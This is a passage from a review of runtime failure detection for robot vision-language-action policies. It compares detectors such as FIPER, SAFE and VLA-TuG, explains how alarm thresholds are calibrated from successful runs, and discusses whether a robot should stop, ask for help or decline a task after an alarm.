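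loss = max( 0, margin − highest score in the failed run + highest score in the successful run )

The training can therefore ignore the ordinary moments of a failed run. A second term rewards scores that are higher after their sharpest rise than before it.

On simulated tasks that were not in the detector's training data, the method had a balanced accuracy of 83% with the model OpenVLA and 89% with π0, compared with 78% and 80% for the best version of SAFE and 51% and 63% for the distance between features. On two sets of new tasks with a physical arm, the method reached 91% and 97%. But the thresholds behind these results allowed false alarms on 15% to 25% of successful runs, a rate many users would find too high.

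The researchers also tried a vision-language model as a monitor. It took 2.3 seconds per step and had a balanced accuracy of 71%. Their own detector took a thousandth of a second per step and had a balanced accuracy of 84%. The vision-language model had 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might have been more accurate, though probably slower.

A failure detector can be highly accurate even if its alarms come too late. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to review 3,180 recorded runs and mark when each failure began. They trained a detector, VLA-TuG, only on what happened up to that moment, so that it would learn the signs of an approaching failure rather than its aftermath.

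The researchers then measured the share of failures each detector caught by the time the failure began, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0% to 40%. An alarm triggered at random at the start of each run would score 20%. When the simulated tests required a skill absent from training, such as pushing a button, VLA-TuG scored 39%, compared with 30% for a version of SAFE. On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG scored 68%. With a physical robot, its score fell from 48% on familiar tasks to 26% on new ones, only slightly better than the random alarm.

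### Setting thresholds from successful runs

Designers usually set the threshold for these detectors by applying a version of the rank-based method to successful runs. The steps within a run are correlated, so each run counts as one observation, and 50 runs of 200 steps provide 50 observations rather than 10,000.

Lee and Har therefore took the highest score in each of 50 successful runs and set the threshold at the second highest of these. Under the same conditions, a new successful run exceeds it at most 2 times in 51, or about 4% of the time. The number of runs limits how strict the guarantee can be. Römer's group had only ten successful runs for each physical task, and a new successful run has a 1 in 11 chance of scoring higher than all ten, so even a threshold set at the highest score guarantees only a false-alarm rate of about 9%.

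The most accurate version of FIPER used a separate threshold for each time step, but the paper's guarantee does not cover these thresholds. False alarms add up over the steps of a run, as they do over repeated checks of outcomes. If each of 50 independent steps had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 92% of successful runs would have at least one. This version flagged only 35% of successful runs, because real steps are correlated and FIPER requires two high scores at once. A version with a guarantee for the whole run flagged 16% of successful runs but caught only 72% of failures.

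Both rates are above the target of 1% to 10%, partly because the tests included successful runs in changed settings, which the guarantee doesn't cover. For example, if someone repaints the kitchen, the novelty score may rise on every run, including successful ones.

One of Lee and Har's tests probably shows this effect. They changed the surroundings in a set of simulated tasks and used a novelty score based on clusters of familiar features. The score ranked failures above successes very well, with an AUROC of 0.948, but its balanced accuracy was only 68% with the threshold from the original surroundings. A threshold set from successful runs in the new surroundings might have worked much better, but a newly arrived robot has no such runs.

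VLA-TuG sets its threshold using both successful and failed runs, which allows it to guarantee limits on missed failures as well as false alarms. If the data can't support both limits, the method gives no threshold. In simulation, this happened in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the limits. Where it did give a threshold, the limit on false alarms held on new tasks in 40% to 86% of the experiments, compared with at most 21% for two standard methods. Leaving out the experiments without a threshold may explain part of this difference, since it probably removed some of the hardest cases.

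On familiar tasks, VLA-TuG's limits held in every experiment, while one of the standard methods kept its false-alarm limit in only 57% to 71% of them. Some misses are expected, because the standard guarantee holds only on average over the sets of runs a designer might have collected, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too low. VLA-TuG's stricter guarantee has to hold for at least 90% of such sets.

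### What should the robot do after an alarm?

The simplest response to detecting such a situation is to stop. This is usually safe for a robot arm above a table but not for a drone in the air, which needs something like a cautious backup policy that slows down and lands.

Asking a person for help is practical only if there are few false alarms. Suppose a robot attempts 100 tasks and would fail at 20 of them. At the detection and false-alarm rates of FIPER's most accurate version, it would interrupt someone about 46 times, 18 of them justifiably. With the stricter version, it would interrupt someone about 27 times, 14 of them justifiably, but it would miss six failures instead of two. Which version is better depends on how serious a failure would be, from a dropped sponge to an injured person.

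A third response is to let the model reason further. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) measures how far the combined features of the image and the instruction lie from those of successful tasks. A small network uses this distance to decide what happens next. The robot acts if the task is familiar and declines if it is very unfamiliar. For tasks in between, the model's vision-language part describes the scene and the steps required, and adds this text to the instruction. The system then checks the distance again, and the robot either acts or declines.

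The researchers tested this on 1,440 simulated runs with two models. The robot declined 682 tasks, and 641 of these (94%) would have failed. Declining at random would have been right about 56% of the time, because that is the share of all runs that failed without the detector. Success rates did not fall on any group of tasks, and there were 71 more successes overall. The check delayed the first movement by about half a second, or 1.6 seconds when the model reasoned further, but it saved time overall because the robot no longer spent minutes on hopeless tasks.

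On a physical arm, the success rate rose from 90% to 97% on familiar tasks and from 37% to 50% when unfamiliar objects were nearby. In the second group, the arm declined 15 of 30 attempts, 11 of which would have failed, so it missed up to four successes. The system decides only once, before the robot moves, so it won't respond if someone puts a vase beside the cup after that.

VLA-TuG can respond during a run, and it estimates what kind of failure is coming, such as a bad grasp. In one demonstration, a robot was about to miss a toy mushroom and hit the table. The alarm paused the policy, another program moved the wrist camera towards the mushroom, and the policy resumed and grasped the toy. Podolinsky and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and did not measure how often such corrections succeed.
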